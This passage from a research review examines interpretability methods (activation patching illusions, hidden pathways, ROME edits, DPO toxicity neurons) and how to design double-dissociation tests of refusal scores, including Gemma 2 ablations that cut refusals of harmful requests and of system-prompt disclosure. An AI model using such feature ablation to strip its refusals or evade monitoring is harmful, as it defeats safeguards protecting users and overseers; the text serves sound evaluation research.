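where h is the original activation and s is the one from the other run. Here v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two runs differ by 4 in the first number, so s·v − h·v = 4/√2, and multiplying this by v adds 2 to both the first and the second number. The difference in the disconnected number has spilled over into the dormant one, which the network then doubles. The researcher gets the predicted output from two numbers that the network never uses to produce it.

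Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. To choose the right name, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. Some heads write this information to the residual stream and later heads read it. One MLP block between them had seemed to play little part in the task. The team searched both this block and the residual stream for a direction that carried the information. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. The table shows how far each patch reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A figure above 100% means the wrong name took the lead on average.

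| Patch | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the direction's success is little evidence of anything the block learned. The three results for the residual stream agree much better, so the direction there probably does carry the information.

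### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for illusions would also reject good explanations.

Wu and colleagues use the example of the third hidden number in the tiny network, which carries the signal by design. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along the connected part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the right explanation would count as an illusion by that test.

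This calculation uses a direction shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a length of exactly 1. Rescaling the connected part removes the discrepancy and brings the output back to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the discrepancy larger. The rescaled test still doesn't help in this network, because the mixture of the first two numbers also passes it. The output depends on only one combination of the hidden numbers, so every direction that affects it has the same connected part. A real MLP block has hundreds of outputs, so the test can distinguish between directions there.

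Wu and colleagues also make a more general point that doesn't depend on this example. A model's activations naturally vary in ways that later parts of the model ignore, so a direction the model really uses may have a large disconnected part. If removing that part weakens the intervention's effect, that is reason to suspect the intervention works for the wrong reason, but it isn't proof.

They also doubt that the direction in the MLP block had much effect, since it switched only 4.2% of the answers. The right name's lead can shrink a lot without changing the model's answer. If the name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead would halve, but the model would still choose it. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several parts often contribute to one signal, so a part that halves the lead matters even if it can't switch the answer by itself.

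The two teams disagree more about what to call the result than about GPT-2 itself. In their own search, Wu and colleagues found hardly any information about name position in the MLP blocks. On either team's account, a researcher who concluded from the 46.7% that the block tracks name position would be wrong. Similarly, if someone trains a direction in an MLP block to switch refusal on or off, its success doesn't show that the block takes part in the model's ordinary refusals. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream a safer place to search, because all the information at a word position has to pass through it.

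### Harmless and harmful off-distribution activations

The misleading patch in the tiny network set the second hidden number to 2, but that number is 0 for every input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies when off-distribution activations like this one matter. They are easy to create. For example, if a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first number from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The paper found that adding the difference between two average activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder and patching along trained directions all moved real models' activations away from their natural range.

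Such a departure is often harmless. In the tiny network, a researcher could set the first hidden number to a million without changing the output. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being made. How the intervention works matters for explaining the model's ordinary behaviour, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

Grant and colleagues construct a harmful case using a difference in averages, the method used to find many refusal and honesty directions. Their network has three later units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns an example to class A if the sum of the units' outputs is above zero. Each class has two examples, and the researcher tries to make the network classify the B examples as A by adding the average difference between the classes.

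| Example | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds on both B examples. On the first, it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural example. Grant and colleagues call such a route a hidden pathway. On the second, it works through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A. A 100% success rate would not show that half of the successes came through a hidden pathway.

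Hidden pathways can also cause unexpected behaviour when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context input. When the context input is weak, the network still classifies the patched example as A. At a strength of 0.8, it classifies the patched example as C, although the unpatched network never answers C at that strength. Similarly, steering might seem to make a model more honest on every test prompt but have a very different effect in an untested conversation.

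### Looking for hidden pathways in real models

In a real model, nobody knows which interventions succeeded through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The planted pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not affect the models' normal answers. After each successful intervention, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

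On the pronoun task, the altered activations in these false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than those in genuine successes. Using distance from the nearest natural activation to detect false successes was therefore worse than guessing in every model, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activation can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism may need a larger change.

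Liu and Chen's own detector reruns the intervention while holding each neuron later in the model within the range it normally has when the model gives that answer, then measures how much of the preference for the answer disappears. Averaged over settings, its AUROCs were 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. This is close to a test of whether the detector works at all, because its method nearly matches the way they planted those pathways. When they planted pathways that kept each neuron within its normal range and made only the combination unusual, the detector scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in some settings, but no version was reliable in all of them.

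Searching for a direction made the problem much worse. When Liu and Chen trained directions in models with the more visible kinds of hidden pathway, 81 to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. For "is" and "are", the share ranged from almost none in GPT-2 small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A search that rewards only the right answer does not favour the model's own mechanism over an easier shortcut.

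The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. When the intervention was an ordinary patch, a difference in averages or a trained direction, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on neurons outside their normal ranges. But when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of the few remaining successes on the "is" and "are" task in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. The same check also detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways whose neurons stayed in range, so hidden pathways of that kind could be common but unnoticed in unmodified models.

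### Editing a fact where the model doesn't keep it

To support a claim about where a model stores something, researchers often change the model there and show that its behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, got right.

To locate a fact, they added random noise to the name of its subject. In one example, this cut the probability that the model would place the Space Needle in Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP blocks and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. To edit a fact, they used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as saying that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

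Edits did not succeed more often at layers where restoring the activations helped more, although they should if editing works best where the model stores a fact. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between restoration effect and edit success was −0.13, and it was close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across all the edits, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%.

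There was little variation in ROME's success for location to predict, because ROME succeeded at least 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for location to explain, but location added at most about 3 percentage points. The link was strongest when the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is nearly the same task they had used to locate the facts.

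Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. In many layers of GPT-2 XL, they found that a ROME edit was nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention lost almost all of its effect without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore activate a dormant path in a layer that never held the fact. This is fine if the goal is only to change the answer, but the edit's success is not evidence of where the fact was stored.

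Patching and ablation can also disagree without any hidden pathway or self-repair, because they measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a simplified model in which the contributions of the parts are added. Suppose such a model has two parts and refuses a request when their total is above zero. Each part contributes 2 on a harmful request, for a total of 4, and −1 on a harmless one, for a total of −2.

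| Change to one part on the harmless request | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | Answers |
| Delete it | −1 | Answers |
| Replace it with its value on the harmful request | 1 | Refuses |

The effect of patching a part depends on the difference between its two values, which is 3, while the effect of deleting it depends only on its value on the current request. Two researchers could therefore both measure correctly, yet one could report that either part can control refusal by itself and the other that neither part matters.

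### Did training switch off a few toxic neurons?

This problem has affected at least one explanation of how safety training works. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular training method, uses pairs of replies in which people prefer one to the other. It adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred replies more likely relative to the others, and can make models much less toxic. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) attributed the drop in toxicity mainly to weaker activity in a small number of neurons that promote toxic words.

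Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether those neurons were enough to explain the effect. They set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity in four pre-DPO models to their average values after DPO, and left the rest of each model unchanged. If the explanation were complete, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did with DPO. The models completed 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and a classifier scored the results from 0 to 1.

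| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 neurons changed | Four large groups changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium but only about 3% in Llama. Changing those neurons did lower toxicity, so the original explanation was partly right, but it overstated how much of DPO's effect they produced.

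Yang and colleagues found that DPO slightly changed the activity of neurons throughout the MLP blocks. Afterwards, between 52% and 58% of the neurons contributed less to toxicity and the rest contributed more, with a net reduction. The team sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their outputs pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. Changing all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two of the four models and nearly as much in the other two.

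This is good evidence that the effect is widespread, but weaker evidence that the four groups fully explain DPO. Yang and colleagues selected only neurons that had moved in the helpful direction, so a large drop in toxicity was likely. The patched models also scored lower than the DPO models on a test of language quality, which may explain some of the drop. And the patch held each neuron at an average value, which copied the effect of training but also removed the neuron's normal response to the text.

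In the same experiments, a successful intervention could have suggested another wrong explanation of how DPO works. Subtracting a single toxicity direction from the final layer lowered Gemma's score to 0.260, almost the same as DPO's 0.245. DPO had made small changes to a great many neurons, but someone who compared only these two scores might have concluded that it works by suppressing that direction in the final layer. This matters when checking that a model is still safe after further training, because a developer who monitored only the 256 toxic neurons could miss a return of toxic output caused by small shifts in thousands of others.

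## How should a double dissociation test of a safety score be designed?

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* describes an experiment on Google's Gemma 2 9B that comes close to a textbook double dissociation between two kinds of refusal. The model refused both to give harmful instructions and to reveal its system prompt. If these refusals depend on different parts of the model, a single refusal score that counts both combines two different things.

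### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at layer 20 into features. For each kind of refusal, they picked the 250 features most active on the refused prompts compared with neutral questions, such as "What is the speed of light?". They then removed one set of features at a time and scored the replies, using a phrase-matching program to detect wording typical of refusals and a language model to rate each reply's compliance from 0 to 5. The brackets give 95% intervals.

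| Features removed | Harmful requests refused (phrases) | System-prompt questions refused (phrases) | Rise in compliance, harmful (judge) | Rise in compliance, system prompt (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| For harmful requests | 55% | 100% | +0.85 (0.30 to 1.50) | +0.05 (−0.25 to 0.35) |
| For system-prompt questions | 95% | 35% | +0.05 (0.00 to 0.15) | +0.20 (−0.15 to 0.55) |

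Each ablation reduced the kind of refusal it targeted and had little effect on the other kind, as measured by the phrase score. Only the effect on harmful requests is clear when measured by the judge's score, because the interval for the system-prompt effect includes zero.

The judge also sorted the replies into types, which helps to explain the disagreement. Before the ablation, 65% of the replies about the system prompt were outright refusals and 35% were deflections, which avoid the question without saying no. Afterwards, 40% were refusals, 50% were deflections and 10% were neither. Gemma therefore still avoided the question 90% of the time, although the phrase score had dropped to 35%. The phrase-matching program had counted all the original deflections as refusals but evidently missed most of the new ones. The ablation seems to have changed the way Gemma declined more than how often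 it declined.

A steering experiment in the same study supports this explanation. The researchers added the direction for harmful requests to Gemma's activations while it answered questions about its system prompt. Words and phrases about safety and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same size. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time. In one case, steering changed its answer from calling the system prompt confidential to calling disclosure of the prompt "irresponsible and harmful".

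However, the judge's score may have missed a real effect. The researchers do not mention giving Gemma a system prompt to hide, and without one it had nothing to reveal, even if it had become more likely to reveal one. A better test would put a code word in the system prompt and count how often the model revealed it.

The study used only 10 to 20 prompts per cell. With 20 prompts, the two ablations' phrase scores differ by too much to be chance, so the small sample is not the main problem with that comparison. It is a bigger problem for the claim that an ablation spared a behaviour, because a model that refuses 20 out of 20 prompts could have a true refusal rate as low as 83%.

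### Comparing the lesions with each other

A dissociation claim should rest on a test of the difference between the two effects. Researchers sometimes report a dissociation only because one effect is statistically significant and the other is not. Suppose a lesion lowers refusals about fraud by 20 points, with an interval from 2 to 38, and refusals about weapons by 12 points, with an interval from −6 to 30. Only the first interval excludes zero, but the difference between the effects is 8 points, with an interval from about −17 to 33. There is therefore little evidence that the lesion affected fraud refusals more than weapons refusals.

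The researcher should test the difference directly. With two lesions and two tasks, the relevant quantity is the interaction:

interaction = (effect of lesion 1 on task 1 − its effect on task 2) − (effect of lesion 2 on task 1 − its effect on task 2)

For Gemma's phrase scores, the difference between the two differences is (45 − 0) − (5 − 65) = 105 points. For the judge's scores, it is (0.85 − 0.05) − (0.05 − 0.20) = 0.95. Treating the four published intervals as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.7, which excludes zero, so there is an interaction even by the judge's score.

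An interaction is not enough to show a double dissociation, because a single dissociation also produces one. A double dissociation requires each lesion to damage its own task more than the other lesion does. Of the 0.95 interaction, 0.80 comes from the lesions' different effects on harmful requests. On system-prompt questions, removing the matching features raised compliance by only 0.15 more than removing the others did, with an interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.6. Because that interval includes zero, the experiment shows only a single dissociation by the judge's score.

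### Ceilings and scales

Equal changes inside a model can look unequal when expressed as percentages. Suppose a lesion lowers the log-odds of refusing by 2 on both tasks. The refusal rate might then fall from 99% to 93% on the first task and from 80% to 35% on the second. Someone who looked only at the percentages might conclude that the lesion had spared refusal on the first task.

Converting every score to log-odds would remove this false dissociation but could create others. Drops from 99% to 89% and from 60% to 50% are both 10 percentage points, but in log-odds they are 2.5 and 0.4. Nobody knows which scale reflects the model's underlying tendency to refuse. According to *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* (2019), psychologists who infer separate processes from interactions assume that the underlying variables map linearly onto scores, which is a strong assumption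 and probably false.

A crossing between two lesions doesn't depend on this assumption. If one lesion leaves 55% of refusals and the other leaves 95%, the first lesion's score is still lower after any conversion that preserves the order of scores. This is another reason to compare the lesions on the same task.

Scores at a ceiling or floor can hide even a crossing. Gemma refused every harmful and system-prompt question before the ablations, so smaller losses could have gone unnoticed. Measuring the refusal margin or testing borderline requests would reveal them. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) describe the same problem in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*. Healthy people score almost perfectly, so their results show almost nothing about how each score falls as a shared resource runs down.

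Bates and colleagues also argue that researchers need to know how strongly two scores normally correlate, because a small gap between them is unusual only if they nearly always rise and fall together. In their patients, correlations between pairs of tests ranged from .21 to .84, and methods that ignored the correlation could miss many dissociations, especially when it was high.

John Crawford, a psychologist, and Paul Garthwaite, a statistician, built this idea into their criteria for a dissociation in a single patient. The conventional rule required the patient to be impaired on one task and within normal limits on the other. A patient can meet that rule with only a trivial difference between the scores, if one is just below the limit and the other just above it. Crawford and Garthwaite therefore also required the gap between the patient's standardised scores to be unusual compared with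 the gaps in a control group. In simulations of patients who were equally impaired on both tasks, the conventional rule very often produced false dissociations, while the stricter criteria had an acceptable error rate.

For a language model, the control group could be a few hundred copies with random lesions. Suppose a targeted lesion puts refusals about fraud 2.4 standard deviations below the average for these copies, and refusals about weapons 1.6 below. If the limit is 2, the conventional rule finds a dissociation. With a large control group, the size of the gap is approximately

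z = (z₁ − z₂) / √(2 − 2r)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two standardised scores and r is their correlation among the controls. If r is 0.8, z is −0.8/0.63, or about −1.3, which is not unusual. If r is 0.95, the same gap gives a z of about −2.5, which is. Each result concerns one lesion, so a double dissociation would need a second lesion with the opposite gap, as well as the crossing.

### Plotting one score against the other

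State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in the 1970s, needs no assumption about the shape of the scales. The researcher plots one score against the other, with one point for each condition. If a single hidden variable, l, drives both scores and raising it never lowers either, then as Titz (2025), in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, sets out,

dy/dx = (dy/dl) / (dx/dl) ≥ 0

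The points should therefore lie on one curve that never slopes downwards. If they don't, either there are at least two hidden variables or the assumption about direction was wrong. *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) uses the same principle for its reversed association.

When a model becomes stricter, its count of correct answers rises on harmful requests but falls on harmless ones, which breaks the assumption about direction. The researcher should therefore plot refusals of harmful requests against refusals of harmless ones, since strictness raises both. The result is closely related to a receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots a detector's correct detections against its false alarms as its threshold for reporting a signal falls. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* describes the state trace as a generalisation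 of that curve.

The following numbers are invented.

| Condition | Harmful requests refused (x) | Harmless requests refused (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push towards complying | 35% | 3% |
| Weak push towards complying | 70% | 14% |
| No intervention | 80% | 20% |
| Push towards refusing | 98% | 70% |
| Harm recognition removed | 60% | 45% |
| Reaction to alarming words removed | 78% | 6% |

In the first four conditions, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rise together, so a change in strictness is enough to explain these results. Removing harm recognition breaks this pattern, because the model then refuses fewer harmful requests than after the weak push (60% against 70%) but more harmless ones (45% against 14%). Removing the reaction to words breaks it in the other direction, because the model then refuses more harmful requests than after the weak push and fewer harmless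 ones.

That last comparison requires the weak push. Without it, the point (78, 6) would fit on a rising curve between (35, 3) and (80, 20), and the lesion would seem only to have made the model a little more lenient. Correlations are a poor substitute for the plot. In an example from Titz, moving one point off the curve only reduced the correlation from .96 to .89.

Gemma's three conditions give a very small state trace. By the phrase score, the points are (100, 100), (55, 100) and (95, 35), with harmful requests first. The line between the last two slopes steeply downwards, and fitting them to a rising curve would mean changing both rates for harmful requests by at least 20 points. By the judge's score, the rises in compliance are (0, 0), (0.85, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.20). The line between the last two also slopes downwards, but changing the two system-prompt values by 0.075 each would remove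 the slope, and their margins of error are several times larger than that.

Statistical tests do this more carefully by finding the single rising curve that best fits the data and checking whether chance could explain the remaining misfit. Bartsch, Mizrak and Oberauer (2026), in *Interactions of working and long-term memory*, applied such a test to an experiment in which 50 people memorised pairs of words and pictures. Fifteen seconds of arithmetic before the memory test mainly hurt performance on small sets of pairs. Reusing the same words and pictures across trials, which causes interference from earlier trials, mainly hurt performance on large sets. The researchers did not consider this double dissociation conclusive, so they plotted accuracy on small sets against accuracy on large ones in the four combinations of conditions. No single rising curve fitted (p < 0.001), and a second experiment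 with coloured shapes gave the same result (p = 0.002). A memory model with only one underlying variable also failed to reproduce the data.

*Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* applied this test to published studies of reasoning and category learning that other researchers had cited as evidence for separate processes, and many of the dissociations disappeared. However, a single curve does not prove that there is only one process. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* explains that several hidden variables can also produce a single curve, for example if they always change together.

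### Controls that change as much

A large lesion may impair a model whatever information it removes. As a control, the Gemma researchers also removed random features, which left the refusal rates unchanged. But their autoencoder had about 16,000 features, of which only about 91 were active at a time. A random set of 250 would contain one or two active features on average, so the control may have removed almost nothing. It is still useful for ruling out damage from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the activations.

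Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, match the size of the change more closely. In image classifiers, they replaced the output of one block (a part of a layer) with its average. This ablation changes the numbers in the activation, and the control applies the same changes in a shuffled order. For example, if the ablation changes three numbers by (−3, 0, 2), the control might change them by (0, 2, −3). The shuffled change has the same total size and enters the model at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed.

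In the smallest MambaVision model, the most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, but the shuffled controls lowered it by 1.29 points on average. The model was apparently sensitive to any change of that size at that place, so the drop was little evidence of what the ablated block did. Without the controls, most researchers would have called that block the most important. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, some ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls did, so the method can detect the loss of specific information.

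Shuffling can be too harsh if it moves a large change to a number that is normally small. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the controls did 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore used a second control, which keeps each change where it is but randomly flips its sign. They also recommend several shuffles per block. In one model, the damage attributed to a block's content was 1.65 points with a single shuffle but 0.32 when averaged over ten.

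Researchers also need controls when they remove several parts together to detect ones that can substitute for each other. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest MambaVision model lowered its score by 20.6 points, nearly seven times the sum of the separate losses. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks lowered it by at most 7.8 points. The blocks therefore carried important information together, which was hard to see from the single ablations.

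These controls were used on image classifiers, but they would also work for removing features or a direction from a language model. The real lesion would have to lower the targeted score more than its shuffled and sign-flipped versions do.

### How many prompts

Asiaee's framework for testing claims about interventions starts with a precise statement of what the researcher is estimating. Asiaee asks for the population of prompts, the population of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. For a number of prompts, n, fixed in advance, the margin of error is at most

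√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

where δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 0.05, 20 prompts give a margin of 30 percentage points, and a margin of 5 points takes 738 prompts. If the researcher tries 100 candidate lesions and reports the best, the simplest correction divides δ by 100, which raises the requirement to about 1,660.

These are worst-case figures. Asiaee also describes intervals that narrow when the scores vary little. In a test on GPT-2 small, these intervals reduced the number of samples needed to establish that restoring a set of 13 attention heads recovered at least 90% of a behaviour from 1,875 to 102. Running both lesions on the same prompts usually also reduces the number needed, because differences between prompts then largely cancel out.

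The intervals remain valid if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they are clear enough. With ordinary intervals, someone who keeps adding prompts until the result looks significant will report too many false effects. Bartsch and colleagues extended their first experiment from 29 to 50 people because the early evidence was ambiguous, but they used Bayesian statistics, which in their view allows this.

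The choice of interventions can matter as much as the number of prompts. In one of Asiaee's examples, a simplified version of a small image classifier agreed with the original 98% of the time when 10% of its internal values were swapped, but only 56% of the time when half were. Asiaee says that a narrow interval doesn't show that the score captures the right mechanism. A very large sample of Gemma's replies would likewise have given a precise phrase score without showing that it captured the right mechanism.

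### From the lesions to the safety score

The Gemma experiment tests whether two kinds of refusal are separate. A researcher who wants to know what a benchmark's refusal score measures would also need to run the lesioned model on that benchmark. The table shows the predicted changes in refusals for a case where the assumed mechanism is recognition of harm and the rival is a reaction to alarming words.

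| Part removed | Harmful requests in plain words | Harmless requests in alarming words | Benchmark, if its score depends on recognition | Benchmark, if its score depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of harm | Fall | Unchanged | Fall | Unchanged |
| Reaction to wording | Unchanged | Fall | Unchanged | Fall |

The two diagnostic sets of prompts test whether the lesions affect different mechanisms. If they do, the benchmark results can show which mechanism the score depends on. If either mechanism is enough to produce a refusal, the benchmark score may stay about the same after each lesion alone, so the researcher should remove both parts together.

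The full test would go in this order:

1. The researcher names the assumed mechanism and a specific rival. A vague rival, such as "surface features", fits almost any result.
2. The researcher writes down the predicted pattern in numbers, along with the layer and scoring method. For example, each lesion might have to lower its own diagnostic score by at least 30 points more than the other lesion does, and change the other diagnostic score by no more than 5. Fixing the layer matters because Gemma's results depended on it. At layer 31, removing the features for harmful requests raised compliance with system-prompt questions by 0.65, more than the 0.20 from removing the system-prompt features.
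3. The researcher selects the parts to remove using prompts that will not appear in the test. These prompts should come in pairs that differ only in the property of interest. The Gemma team kept its two sets of prompts separate but used only ten of each kind to select features. The harmful prompts asked for instructions and the neutral ones for facts or explanations, and at layer 9 the main "harmful" features concerned step-by-step guides and do-it-yourself projects.
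4. The researcher applies each lesion at several doses. In Gemma, removing more features lowered the targeted refusals further and left the others near their starting level. Doses also supply the extra points that a state trace needs.
5. The researcher runs several size-matched controls at every dose. To claim that a lesion spared a task, the researcher should show that the whole interval for its effect lies within the limit from step 2. An effect that is merely not significant could still be large.
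6. The researcher checks general ability. Gemma continued to answer neutral questions, but a model can answer without refusing and still be wrong or incoherent. The check should cover accuracy on unrelated questions and whether the model can still summarise the test requests. If it can't, a drop in refusals may just mean that it no longer understands them.
7. The researcher scores the replies in two ways that are likely to fail for different reasons, such as the refusal margin and whether the reply gave away the requested information. If the scores disagree, the claim should become narrower. The Gemma results, for instance, support a claim about how the model words its refusals to reveal its system prompt.
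8. The researcher repeats the test on models from other developers, selecting the parts again by the same rule. The Gemma team repeated its main steering experiment on a smaller Gemma 2 model and found a weaker version of the effect, but it did not repeat the ablations in another model family.

A failed test also needs careful interpretation, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the lesion, or the lesion may have taken effect through a route that the intact model never uses. The sizes in step 2 are examples, and researchers should set their own according to how large a difference would change how they interpret the safety score.

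### When the weights are closed

Anyone with enough computing power can run this test on an open model. With a closed model, outsiders can write the prompts and score the replies, but only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can remove parts of the model. Testing an open model instead can help improve the method, but it can't establish what produced the closed model's score, because the two models may refuse for different reasons.

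Developers have an interest in the result, so it would be better to divide the work between the developer and an outside group. The outside group could write down the predictions and withhold the test prompts until the developer has selected the parts to remove. The developer would then run the lesions and the size-matched controls, and return the replies under code names. The outside group would score the replies before learning which lesion produced each one. Neither side could then easily adjust its choices to suit the outcome, although the outside group would still have to trust that the developer had run the lesions as described. An interface that let the outside group edit activations without downloading the weights would reduce the need for trust.

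A capable model that no longer refuses is also dangerous to share. The developer could return only refusal margins for the most hazardous requests. For tests that require full replies, the group could use harmless stand-ins, such as the hidden code word.

Some developers let customers fine-tune their closed models. Outsiders could use this to run something like the experiment in which two copies of a model learned opposite facts about what a grader rewards, and compare how each copy's safety score changed. Without access to the activations, they would have to infer from behaviour what the training had altered.
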